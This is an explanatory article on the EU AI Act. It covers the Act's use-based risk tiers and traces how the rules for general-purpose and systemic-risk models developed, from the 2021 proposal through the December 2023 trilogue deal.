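# The EU AI Act's use-based risk tiers and its late rules for general-purpose AI models

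## What does the AI Act regulate, and how does it sort AI by use?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Most of it concerns finished AI products and what they are used for. For example, it imposes heavy duties for a program that ranks job applicants but none for a spam filter. Lawmakers added a part during the negotiations that deals with general-purpose models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT. The Act covers nearly every sector of the economy, but not AI for purely military use.

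### How the Act became law

An EU law of this kind starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, have equal power to amend it. Each works out its own position, and their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a single text. Both Parliament and the Council must approve that text.

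The AI Act took a little over three years to pass. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council fixed its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the trilogue produced a political deal in December 2023. Parliament passed the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member states approved it on 21 May (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Because the Act is a regulation, it binds companies in every member state without national parliaments having to write it into their own laws.

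### The product-safety model

The European Commission based its proposal on EU product-safety law, and much of the Act is hard to understand without that background. For toys, for example, EU law sets general essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards written by European standards bodies. If a manufacturer follows those standards, the toy is legally presumed to comply. Before selling it, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, which means checking the toy against the requirements and documenting the result. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body must do the checking. Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities follow up complaints and inspect products, and they can order recalls or impose fines. According to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, more than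 20 sectors work this way, including medical devices and radio equipment.

A scheme like this needs a product, a maker and a moment when the product enters the market, and the Act defines all three.

The product that the AI Act regulates is the AI system, defined as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Some software doesn't meet this definition. A model is the trained component inside an AI system. The European Commission explains in its Q&A on the Act that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

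The provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal, likens the provider to the manufacturer in safety law.

A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity, such as an employer that buys screening software. The 2021 draft called deployers "users".

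An AI system comes under the Act when it is placed on the market or put into service. The Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), defines "placing on the market" as making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool but never sells it therefore still comes under the Act once it starts using the tool.

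### The four tiers

The Commission considered several ways to regulate AI, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI application. It chose binding requirements for high-risk uses only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Cost was a large part of the reason. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €3 billion in 2025 if the requirements covered all AI, and €100 million to €500 million if they covered only high-risk uses. Respondents to its public consultation were divided. 42.5% supported limiting the requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% had doubts, and more civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it.

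The Act sorts AI uses into four tiers and bans those in the top tier outright. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal, the banned practices included social scoring, manipulation through subliminal techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children. They also included, with some exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places. The list has since grown to nine entries, according to the Commission's *AI Act* overview page. The newest entry bans "nudification" apps and other systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026.

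The next tier, high-risk systems, are legal only if they first meet a set of requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and existing product law already requires a third party to check that product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes exam scoring and credit scoring.

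European Commission staff drew up the list by starting from 132 use cases in a draft international technical report, adding others, and screening them against ten criteria. The criteria included how severe a harm would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether the people affected could opt out. The Commission conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so the first list rested partly on judgement. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law.

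The third tier imposes only a duty of transparency. A chatbot must disclose that it is a machine where people might otherwise take it for a human, and anyone who makes a deepfake must label it, with exceptions for legitimate purposes such as free expression. All other AI systems fall into the fourth tier, where the Act imposes no requirements.

### What a high-risk system must have

Nearly all of the Act's weight on AI systems falls on the second tier. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must:

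- run a risk management process, to find and reduce the harms the system could cause;
- control the quality of the data behind the system;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs, so that an inspector can later trace what happened;
- give deployers instructions for use;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it;
- reach an adequate level of accuracy, robustness and security.

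The provider then carries out the conformity assessment. For AI inside a regulated product, this is part of the check that the product undergoes anyway. For most uses on the Annex III list, the 2021 proposal let providers do the assessment themselves. The exception was remote biometric identification, which needed an outside assessor unless the provider had followed harmonised standards. The Commission defended self-assessment by arguing that AI was changing fast and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop. That argument is reasonable, but under self-assessment the first outsider to examine the paperwork for a hiring tool, for example, may be an authority investigating a complaint.

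After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents, and have the system assessed again if it changes substantially. Providers of listed systems must also register them in a public EU database. Deployers have lighter obligations, mainly to keep a person in charge and watch how the system behaves. The European Commission expected compliance to cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to build, and human oversight to cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products.

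### How much AI is high-risk?

The Commission's best-known figure, that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, was an assumption rather than a count. Commission staff needed it to estimate the cost of the law. They took the upper forecast for AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion, and applied a compliance cost of 4% to 5%, which gives about €3 billion for all AI. They then used the assumed share to scale that down to high-risk uses. The Commission acknowledged that a precise estimate was impossible because lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, but reasoned that "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications should qualify because high-risk status was meant to be exceptional.

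The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives the range without that explanation. Axel Voss (2022), a Christian Democrat member of the European Parliament, quoted a passage from the consultants' study behind the assessment, in which the researchers assumed a share of 10% of AI investment and admitted that the real proportion was unknown. The Commission still tells the public that, by the estimate at the time, 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That figure uses the top of the range and does not account for the chatbots and deepfakes in the third tier. These numbers are best read as a statement of the drafters' intent to keep most AI outside the law's heavier duties.

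### One piece of software in three tiers

Suppose a company licenses one language model and builds three products on it. The first ranks job applicants by their CVs. The second answers customers' questions on a shop's website. The third removes spam from incoming email.

All three products use the same model, with the same ability to read and judge text. But the first is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Its provider must meet every requirement from risk management to the conformity assessment. The customer-service product belongs to the third tier, so the company must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The spam filter is not on any list and has no duties attached.

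The use tiers depend on a system's purpose rather than its capability, so even a weak model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while the tiers would impose no obligations on the provider of the world's most capable model if it sold the model only to filter spam. Systems in the same field can also be classified differently, because Article 6(3) of the final Act can exempt a system from the high-risk tier if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* offers employers the rule of thumb that a system is probably high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career, and probably not if it does purely logistical work.

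Under Article 3(12), the provider decides what an AI system is for, through the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The provider also makes the first judgement about the system's risk tier, under the supervision of the authorities. A provider might therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by selling software with many possible uses and forbidding the high-risk ones in its terms of service.

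The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. The system would then count as high-risk. A disclaimer alone would not help if the rest of the marketing promotes the use it excludes. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The test would also still depend mainly on how the provider presents the system, so a provider that clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses could stay out of the high-risk tier.

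### Why the drafters chose purpose

The European Commission wrote in 2021 that it classified AI systems by intended purpose "in line with existing product safety legislation". The harms it had in mind also depend on how a system is used. A program that misjudges a text could lose someone an email in one setting and a job in another. Parliament had wanted to start from high-risk sectors, but the Commission rejected such broad categories because a sensitive field like justice also includes low-risk uses, such as managing court documents.

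The technology of the time also suited regulation by use. In 2021 the European Commission noted that most AI systems still followed rules that programmers had written by hand. Most of those that learned from data were built for narrow tasks. Gstrein and colleagues describe how traditional machine learning needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task, and cite a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre and markedly worse in scans from another. Such software can do little beyond its purpose, so a regulator who knows that a program looks for tumours does not need to assess its capabilities separately. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likewise attributes the original design to an expectation that models would be narrow and trained for tasks such as classifying images.

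Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) mentions a recommendation by Jonas Schuett, of the Legal Priorities Project, to define the law's subject by design and capability as well as by use. The Commission instead combined a broad definition of AI with a list of uses. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3a* argues that the proposal should classify systems by their reasonably foreseeable uses as well as the uses their providers intend. The difference is slight for a tumour detector but much larger for a language model, which people can use for thousands of tasks its provider never listed. For such models, ALLAI's objection looks stronger now than it could have in 2021.

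The proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing describes the law as regulating these models according to their capabilities.

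## How did the drafts treat general-purpose AI before and after ChatGPT?

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed almost no duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Member states began to dispute this within months and had been arguing for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The makers' duties changed with nearly every draft, from cooperation in 2021 to a full set of duties on the model itself in Parliament's position of June 2023.

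### The Commission's proposal: cooperation only

The Commission dealt with model makers in recital 60 of its proposal. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and they create no duties. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts that recital 60 named suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" among the third parties that should cooperate, as appropriate, with the providers and users of AI systems. The Commission expected a company that built a high-risk product to get the information it needed from its suppliers.

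That expectation was reasonable for the narrow models of the time. A medical company that commissions a tumour detector can negotiate a contract that lets it inspect the training data, but a start-up that rents access to a much larger company's language model has far less bargaining power.

### The Slovenian text: explicit exclusion

The member state that holds the Council's six-month rotating presidency writes the Council's compromise drafts. In the second half of 2021, that was Slovenia. Its draft of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), contained a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". Under this article, placing such a system on the market would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying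 recital's reasoning that a system that performs generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation or question answering, has no "intended purpose" in the Act's sense. The Act assigned AI systems to tiers by purpose, so these systems did not fall into any tier.

The duties fell instead on whoever chose a high-risk purpose. If a company sold another company's general-purpose system under its own name for ranking job applicants, it became the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had not modified the software. The original maker was again asked only to cooperate, in a recital.

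Slovenia's reason, given in a Council of the EU progress report (2021) dated a week earlier, was that the maker of a general-purpose system might have little or no influence over whether someone else's product met the Act's requirements. But the report also recorded doubts among member states, several of which had noted that most duties would fall on the providers of AI systems. The presidency thought it might be necessary to reconsider how the Act divided responsibility along the supply chain.

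One contributor to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, called the Slovenian change "a double-edged sword". The change would let companies avoid conformity assessments for the systems that needed them most. But a separate article on general-purpose systems also gave lawmakers a place to put rules for those systems alone, and France used it six months later.

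### The French text: some high-risk duties

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with a new Title IA on general-purpose AI systems. If such a system might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy and security. The French drafters left out the requirements on logging and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product.

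The provider would check its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and monitor the system after sale. It would also have to give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply, while protecting its trade secrets. These duties would apply even if the provider sold only a pre-trained model for customers to adapt.

Because a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, the French drafters instructed readers to treat every reference to "intended purpose" as a reference to the system's possible high-risk uses. This was a large change for a law based on intended purpose, because a provider would now have duties for uses it had never advertised. Someone selling a language model would have to manage the risks of exam scoring, credit scoring and every other listed use the model might serve, without knowing how each customer would use it.

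The French text would have exempted many providers from these duties. The exemptions covered micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, as well as any provider that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system.

### The Council's position: details to follow

The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and kept Title IA but rewrote its central article. A September note on the Council's third compromise draft (Council of the EU, 2022) describes changes meant to tailor the requirements to general-purpose systems. The Council's final version, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), extended all the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses. The requirements would apply only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a detailed rule made under powers that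 a law grants, to specify and adapt each one. The Commission would have up to 18 months from the law's entry into force to do this, and would first have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment.

The high-risk requirements would not have bound model makers until the implementing act was in place, and the Council's text did not show how demanding they would eventually be. The duty to cooperate with companies building high-risk products, and to give them the information they needed, would have applied even without the act. The Council explained that this procedure would give member states the final say over how the requirements applied. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* offers a more political explanation, that governments increasingly disagreed about general-purpose AI and avoided a clash by leaving the details for later.

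The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved this position on 18 November 2022, before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, and agreed to send it to the ministers without changes. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, as the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) announced. ChatGPT therefore did not influence the Council's rules on general-purpose AI.

The AI Act was only partly drafted before ChatGPT, though people often describe all of it that way. The use tiers and every Council draft up to December 2022 came before ChatGPT, but Parliament's position came six months after the last of those drafts. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the Council had already excluded general-purpose AI, brought it back in and postponed the details.

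### Testing the exit clause

In Article 4c, the Council kept the French exemption for providers that exclude high-risk uses, but tightened it a little. A provider now had to exclude all high-risk uses in good faith, and the exclusion would not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected or heard of misuse had to take necessary and proportionate measures to stop it.

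Suppose a company sells online access to a language model under terms that forbid every use on the high-risk list. A recruitment agency signs up anyway and builds a tool that ranks job applicants.

If the exclusion is valid, none of Article 4b applies to the company. It doesn't need a risk management process or technical documentation, and it has no duty to monitor the system after sale or to help companies building high-risk products. The agency has become the provider of a high-risk system and must show, among other things, that the data behind its tool are of adequate quality. But it cannot see the data used to train the model, and Article 4b does not require the company to describe them. The applicants whom the tool ranks unfairly did not break the terms, even if the agency did and arguably deserves its difficulties.

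The good-faith condition could have closed this gap or done almost nothing, depending on how courts read it. On a strict reading, hardly any exclusion would be valid, because every provider of a capable language model has reason to think that some customer may misuse it. On a lenient reading, a provider would lose the exemption only if it had specific evidence of misuse, and a provider that doesn't look for it may never have any. The duty to act on misuse has the same weakness. It would also work better for online access, which the company can cut off, than for a model that customers have downloaded.

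A provider using the exemption would have to give up legitimate customers in areas such as education and banking. Still, the exemption would probably have been attractive to a company earning most of its money from chatbots and programming tools. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called such exemptions loopholes for the largest and best-resourced companies in the world. The German industry association Bitkom (2022), by contrast, proposed its own wording for Article 4c that kept an exemption for suppliers that explicitly exclude uses.

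### Parliament's position: duties on the model itself

Parliament moved more slowly than the Council, which gave it time to respond to ChatGPT. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented a draft report in April 2022 but did not expect a committee vote until early 2023. ChatGPT was released in between, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues describe Parliament's text as the first version of the Act to take full account of these developments.

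In April 2023, negotiators considered an internal draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), that would have required model makers to involve independent experts in testing. Model makers would also have had to collect a copy of an identity document and a promise of lawful use from every business customer, and check a random sample of customers' actual uses.

The draft also defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold". It did not set the threshold, and it attached no extra duties to such runs. A new EU AI Office would issue guidelines on the threshold and keep a record of known large training runs. This was an early version of the idea that regulators might use training computation to decide which models to watch.

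Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The main provision on models, Article 28b, applied to foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes Parliament's definition of these as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This definition was narrower than the Council's, which could have covered an ordinary speech recogniser.

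Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a side-by-side table of the competing texts, reproduces Article 28b in full. Before making a foundation model available, its provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those it could not remove;
- use only training data that it had examined for suitability and bias;
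- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, as well as interpretability (how well people can understand the model's workings) and corrigibility (how readily they can correct it);
- design the model to save energy, once standards for this existed;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that would build on it;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

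Providers of models used to generate text, images or other content would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. By June, Article 28b no longer included the customer checks, and it now listed involving independent experts as one example of an appropriate testing method.

These duties applied regardless of how anyone used the model. Article 28b would still have applied if the company in the earlier example had banned every high-risk use in its terms. It would also have applied to a provider that sold its model only for filtering spam, as long as the model met the definition of a foundation model. Open-source release made no difference, because, as Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* notes, Parliament's exemption for open-source components did not extend to foundation models.

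Parliament kept one feature of product-safety law, a legal deadline tied to release. The provider had to comply before making the model available or putting it into service, although the risk work was supposed to take place throughout development.

The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, judged that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 could not meet the requirements and would probably have had to leave the market at once had the May 2023 version been in force. This prediction seems too strong. Article 28b asked for "appropriate" levels of qualities such as interpretability and took account of the state of the art, so a regulator could hardly have demanded more than any developer knew how to achieve. But this wording also made it hard for a company to know when it had done enough. Article 28b also made no distinction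 by size or capability, so a small start-up's foundation model would have carried the same duties as the most powerful one.

### Should the law regulate models or uses?

The case for regulating only uses followed the Act's own logic that harm depends on how someone uses a system. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations, objected to the Council's text because it said broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It also warned that Europe would lose access to general-purpose AI in high-risk areas and that the rules' effect on open-source software was unknown. Its request for an impact assessment was fair, because the Commission's original assessment had not considered such rules.

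Several organisations answered that the companies choosing the uses often cannot control the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) took up an argument by the Dutch organisation ALLAI that if the Act exempted general-purpose systems, the businesses using them would have to bring them up to high-risk standards themselves. For small firms and start-ups, this could be too expensive or even impossible. In a later paper, the Future of Life Institute (2022) added that the original creators, almost all large American or Chinese companies, were best placed to assess their own systems. Both sides could therefore claim to be defending small European businesses, either from expensive AI rules or from responsibility for someone else's product.

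The hiring tool example supports the second argument. If a model learned from its training data to prefer men's CVs, the recruitment agency can test the finished tool for bias and perhaps correct some of it, but it cannot examine the training data or retrain the model. If a hundred agencies use the same model, each has to find the same fault. Gstrein and colleagues report that Kai Zenner, an adviser to the member of Parliament Axel Voss, described Parliament's aim as covering the whole value chain. Providers could then address a problem such as language bias early in development, whatever the model's final application.

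Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) also quotes the institute's argument that general-purpose software can spread into new areas much faster than the EU can pass laws. This argument is weakened somewhat because the Commission could add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but it would still have to notice each new use first. In *AI Now Institute's GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, researchers from several organisations, supported by more than 50 signatories, argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it.

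The governments and Parliament's negotiators began from much the same observation. Slovenia had pointed out that a model's maker has little influence over the finished product. Parliament's negotiators wrote in their April 2023 draft that the company building the product has no control over how the model was developed. Both were right, and together the two points support dividing the duties according to what each company controls, not exempting either one. For example, the agency should answer for the score below which its tool rejects applicants, and the model's maker should answer for the training data.

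Dividing the duties does not resolve how to handle harms that involve no high-risk system. Suppose someone uses a general-purpose model to write malicious software. No company has put a high-risk product on the market, so there is no downstream provider to hold responsible. Under the Council's text, the model maker would have assessed the listed high-risk uses, which did not include writing malware. Article 28b would have required the maker to consider the danger before release if it was reasonably foreseeable.

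## How did the trilogue negotiators agree on rules for models?

When the trilogue began in June 2023, Parliament wanted duties on every foundation model, while the Council wanted adapted high-risk requirements for some general-purpose systems. In December they agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for a small group, a two-tier approach that neither had proposed. The law identifies this group mainly by how much computation went into training the models.

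### Three tiers instead of one

The negotiators left the rules for models until late in the talks. They held their first session on 14 June, directly after Parliament's vote, and agreed on some of the less controversial articles in July. A Council of the EU note dated 25 September still listed foundation models among the political questions to settle later. Spain, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, wanted a full agreement by the end of the year.

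The Spanish presidency outlined a compromise in a Council of the EU note of 17 October, a week before the fourth session. The plan had three tiers:

- Providers of all foundation models would document the model and its training, and evaluate it on benchmarks.
- Providers of "very capable" foundation models would have further duties, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by outside testers whom a new AI Office had vetted.
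- Providers of general-purpose systems used "at scale" would also have to accept regular outside red-teaming, and run a system for assessing and reducing risks. The provisional cut-off was 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

A model would count as very capable if the compute used to train it passed a threshold, measured in FLOP. The provider would then have to notify the AI Office, but could try to show that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, the Office could also place a model in this tier even though it was below the threshold, for example after a warning from scientists. The presidency expected to adjust the threshold as models became more efficient. Much of the mechanism in the final Act had been written down more than seven weeks before the deal.

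At the session on 24 October, the negotiators seemed to accept the tiers. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account, describes Parliament as abandoning its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), another law firm's summary, reports that the negotiators still had to define which models were "high impact", their new term for the top group. Parliament's representatives also opposed financing the AI Office through a fee.

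### What the companies wanted

Developers objected to the Spanish plan at once, but they wanted different things. On the day of the October session, the European AI Forum, an association of European AI companies, published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German model developer Aleph Alpha and two smaller firms. They rejected the compute threshold, arguing that the number of operations used in training was unrelated to a model's risk and that any fixed figure would need constant updating.

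But the signatories accepted binding rules for models. Every provider would have to document its model and carry out internal red-teaming. That would be enough for a provider that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use, but one that kept its model closed would also need outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. These rules would have put the heavier duties on companies with closed models, such as OpenAI with GPT-4, and spared any European developer willing to publish its model.

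Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from the same month, asked negotiators to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications and to leave the most advanced models to a voluntary code. Google also wanted the "at scale" tier removed. It opposed compulsory outside testing because the field had no settled standards and few qualified testers, and because those testers might see the secrets of several competitors.

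Google argued that thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers would be poor indicators of danger. A model with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in a critical sector, while millions might use another model for trivial tasks. The company preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but it admitted that such tests were not yet established. Regulators could not have used them in 2023 to decide which companies had to comply, so Google was in practice arguing for delay.

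### France, Germany and Italy object

In early November the presidency turned its outline into draft articles. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, with the power to demand access to a model. The talks broke down at a meeting on 10 November, when two governments asked the presidency to withdraw its approach to foundation models and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early.

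France and Germany led the resistance to rules for models, arguing that home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral would suffer, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, told the IAPP that when he left the room, the Act's chances had looked like "0% or 10%".

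France's position had changed less than it seemed. Its presidency text had put duties on general-purpose AI eighteen months earlier, but the exemptions in that 2022 text would probably have spared a young company like Mistral, while a rule that applied to every foundation model would not.

Italy joined France and Germany in a paper that the press reported on 19 and 20 November. The three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Although the governments called the self-regulation "mandatory", The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes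 a version in which the rules would bind only companies that signed up to them.

In a passage that TechInformed quotes, the governments followed the logic of the 2021 proposal, arguing that the risks come from how people apply AI systems, not from the underlying technology. Their only concrete demand was that developers write model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and how it works. A good model card would have been useful to a recruitment agency building a hiring tool, but without sanctions, nobody could have made a developer improve a bad one.

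### The Commission's bridge

On 19 November, as news of the joint paper spread, the Commission circulated a possible compromise. It kept the tiers but applied them to general-purpose AI, and introduced codes of practice for models with "systemic risks". This would give the three governments their codes while giving Parliament legal duties behind them. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, credits the Commission with distinguishing ordinary models from systemic ones in this way.

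Negotiators met again on 27 November, after the offer, but still made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next day, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an Act that left out foundation models would be a historic failure.

### What was on the table on 28 November

That same day, eight days before the final session, the presidency sent member states' ambassadors a full draft of the model rules. It assured them in the covering note, published as a Council of the EU document, that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations".

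The draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with standardised methods, keep technical documentation, and give information to companies that built on it. Providers would also need a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content, and a way to mark generated output so that software could detect it. If a model posed systemic risk, its provider would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks, and help the Commission prepare codes of practice. Providers that followed an approved code would be presumed to comply, while others would have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties.

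Under the Council of the EU draft, a model could fall into the systemic-risk group because of either its capabilities or its reach. The law would presume high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and sufficient reach once the model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company that offered a modest chatbot model to 12,000 registered European businesses would therefore have had the heavier duties, however little computation it had used, unless it could persuade the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

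This draft also kept the Council's earlier plan for high-risk uses. If deployers could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet high-risk requirements that the Commission would adapt later.

When the ambassadors discussed rules for models before the trilogue, France still preferred "regulated self-regulation" while other countries were more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. The ambassadors nevertheless approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*.

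### The December session

The final session opened at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and ran until 1 p.m. the next day. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the model rules in those 22 hours. They returned on Friday morning for the disputes over banned practices and national security, and announced a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks.

The model rules had changed in both directions since the presidency's draft:

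| | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency draft, 28 November | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models |
| Evaluating the model | All foundation models | All general-purpose models | Systemic-risk models, including adversarial testing |
| Cybersecurity | All foundation models | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models |
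| Compute presumption | None | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users | No role | Enough for a presumption | One factor for the Commission to consider |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Exemption under discussion | Partial exemption, unless systemic-risk |

The compute threshold fell to a tenth of its November level, which widened the group of providers with heavier duties. That group now also had to carry out adversarial testing (red-teaming). The November definition of systemic risk had mentioned damage to products, capital, services and society. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the December version added harm to fundamental rights.

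Other changes made the rules lighter. Providers of ordinary models no longer had to evaluate them under a standardised method, and a large customer base alone no longer triggered the heavier duties. Most documentation duties disappeared for open-source models without systemic risk, although their providers still needed a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

The two sides also agreed how the Commission could change the thresholds. The presidency had wanted the Commission to use implementing acts, which give member states more influence. But in the Council of the EU note, the presidency had warned governments that it would need to make some concessions to Parliament on such powers. The deal provided for delegated acts instead.

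### What each side got

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", which is right about the main dispute of November. Parliament secured binding rules for models, and companies that broke the Act's obligations faced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted became a way to comply with the law rather than a substitute for it.

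But to get this, Parliament had dropped its demand in October that the same duties apply to all providers. Under the deal, most providers did not have to look for risks before release and only had to write documentation, inform their customers and deal with copyright. The three governments therefore got much of what they wanted for smaller developers, even though they lost the argument about self-regulation.

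The Council gave up its plan to apply adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and the final Act does not include it. The Commission gained the most power. It would supervise the models through its own AI Office, decide which ones posed systemic risk and adjust the thresholds. Genna thought this gave the Commission enough discretion to run an industrial policy simply by choosing which models to designate.

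### Parts from other laws

The negotiators assembled the new chapter largely from existing material. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the substance of the duties to Parliament and the structure to the Council. Parliament had placed Article 28b among the rules for high-risk systems, where it fitted badly. The Council had given general-purpose AI its own title and left the Commission to fill in technical details later, as the final Act does.

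The idea of two levels came from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. All platforms have basic duties under that law, but very large ones must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The presidency's October plan for vetted red-testers copied another part of the same law, under which authorities recognise "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content.

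The right of rebuttal resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. That law presumes a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes certain thresholds, but the company can argue otherwise. Microsoft and Apple did this in 2023 for services including Bing and iMessage. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform has to go to court to challenge its designation. The presidency seems to have taken its user numbers from the Digital Markets Act too, since 45 million end users and 10,000 business users are both gatekeeper thresholds.

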